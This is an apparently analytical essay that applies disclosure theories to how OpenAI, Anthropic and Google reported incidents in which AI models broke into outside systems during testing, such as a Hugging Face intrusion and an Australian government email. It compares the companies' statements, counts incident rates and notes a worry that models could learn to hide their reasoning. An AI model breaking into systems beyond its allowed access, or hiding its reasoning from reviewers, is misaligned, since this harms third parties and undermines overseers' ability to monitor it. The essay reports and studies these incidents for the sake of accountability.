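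Economists can explain the sequence too. In Dye's model, managers can hide bad news because outsiders are unsure whether they have any. After OpenAI's announcement, outsiders had reason to think that other developers had checked their records, and Anthropic publicly urged other developers to do so. This made it harder for a silent developer to pass for one that had not looked. Google's silence doesn't fit this explanation well, unless outsiders still thought it plausible that Google had found nothing.

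### What the companies put in writing

| Disclosure | Hard content | Soft content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 21 July, with updates | Models involved, four other accounts used, outside advisers | Gratitude to Hugging Face, a call for stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Timeline from 12 May, outside investigation, paused training | Regret, a promise to keep sharing what it learns |
| Anthropic, 30 July | 141,006 test runs searched, six affected, dates of each step | "Cautious optimism" that better controls will solve the problem |
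| Anthropic, 31 August | Which tests and training it paused, and what had resumed | Support for a coordinated slowdown across the industry |
| Google, 18 September | Three companies affected in May | A statement that it invests deeply in safe development |

Much of the hard content is specific but not easy to check. A figure in a company's report is much stronger evidence when someone else holds a copy of the record. Hugging Face had its own log of more than 17,000 events, so OpenAI could not have understated that break-in for long. The Australian government likewise had the email and the time it arrived. Nobody outside Anthropic could have checked its first count of three incidents, which turned out to be wrong.

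A pause in training is a potentially strong signal, because it gives competitors time to catch up. OpenAI said that its measures had caused significant costs and delays, but gave no amount. It attributed its tighter safeguards to both the Hugging Face incident and the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model, so the pause cannot be attributed entirely to the incident. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a company's computers are training a model. A two-week pause leaves no public record, whereas the Toxics Release Inventory shows the reduction if Marlow seals a plant.

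### Repair, candour, law or politics

Several of Lindblom's strategies for repairing legitimacy appear in these documents. OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their conduct and told people about it. OpenAI also tried to change expectations by predicting in July that such incidents would become more common, and in August that other companies' models would soon be as capable. These predictions may be correct, and they also make OpenAI's failure look less exceptional.

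Legitimacy repair doesn't fully explain these disclosures, because both companies published damaging facts that outsiders were unlikely to discover and that a company concerned only with its image would have left out. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had seen warning signs in May. Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because a model might learn to hide what it is thinking. It also admitted that its reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed practice tasks.

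Anthropic's correction of its July claim is more ambiguous evidence of candour. The company withdrew a flattering explanation voluntarily, but METR was about to read the same transcripts and might have contradicted it. Anthropic may have acted out of candour, a wish to correct its mistake before an outside reviewer did, or both.

A legal duty to publish is a weaker explanation. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned one in its July and August posts, and companies facing a common deadline would not usually vary as widely as from one day to seven weeks. The law may instead have encouraged delay. The Australian government asked a taskforce to examine whether the breach was a crime, and a company that might face prosecution has reason to check a disclosure carefully before releasing it.

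Political cost theorists would expect companies to disclose to head off regulation. On 31 August, Anthropic asked for a lawful and verifiable way to slow the whole industry as soon as possible. A company trying to avoid rules would be unlikely to ask for this unless it expected the rules to cost its rivals more. In Australia, OpenAI's late notice probably increased its political costs. According to Information Age, the breach gave the government more reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

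Being candid can also hurt a company politically. The letter from Casar's office used dates that Anthropic had disclosed to argue that the company had been slow to look. Google disclosed very few dates, so its critics had less to quote.

A company's silence could be easier to criticise if the company has set its own reporting rules in advance. OpenAI's reporting framework promises an initial notice "as soon as possible" when an incident affects an outside party. If OpenAI had promised to notify victims within a week of discovery, anyone could have seen that it was late in Australia. Anthropic has said it will set clear criteria for what it reports and when. These criteria could be more useful if they include deadlines.

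### How often it happens

The number of published incidents doesn't show how often incidents occur. Suppose two developers each had four incidents. One searches all its transcripts and reports four, while the other searches a quarter of them, finds one and reports it. Ranking them by published incidents would make the first developer look four times as dangerous because it searched more thoroughly.

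The rate of incidents per transcript depends on which transcripts a developer searches. Anthropic's first search found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. After the wider search, the total was seven among 481 million, or about one in 69 million. The rate fell because the first search covered tests in which a model could have reached the internet, while the second added an enormous number of transcripts from other kinds of work. Neither rate measures how often a model would break into a real system if it had the chance.

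OpenAI found the Australian incident only after a review of billions of runs, and Anthropic missed an incident in its first search even though it was looking for that kind of behaviour. A developer that has published no incidents may have searched less. To compare developers, readers would need to know what each one searched, what it counted as an incident and how many it found.
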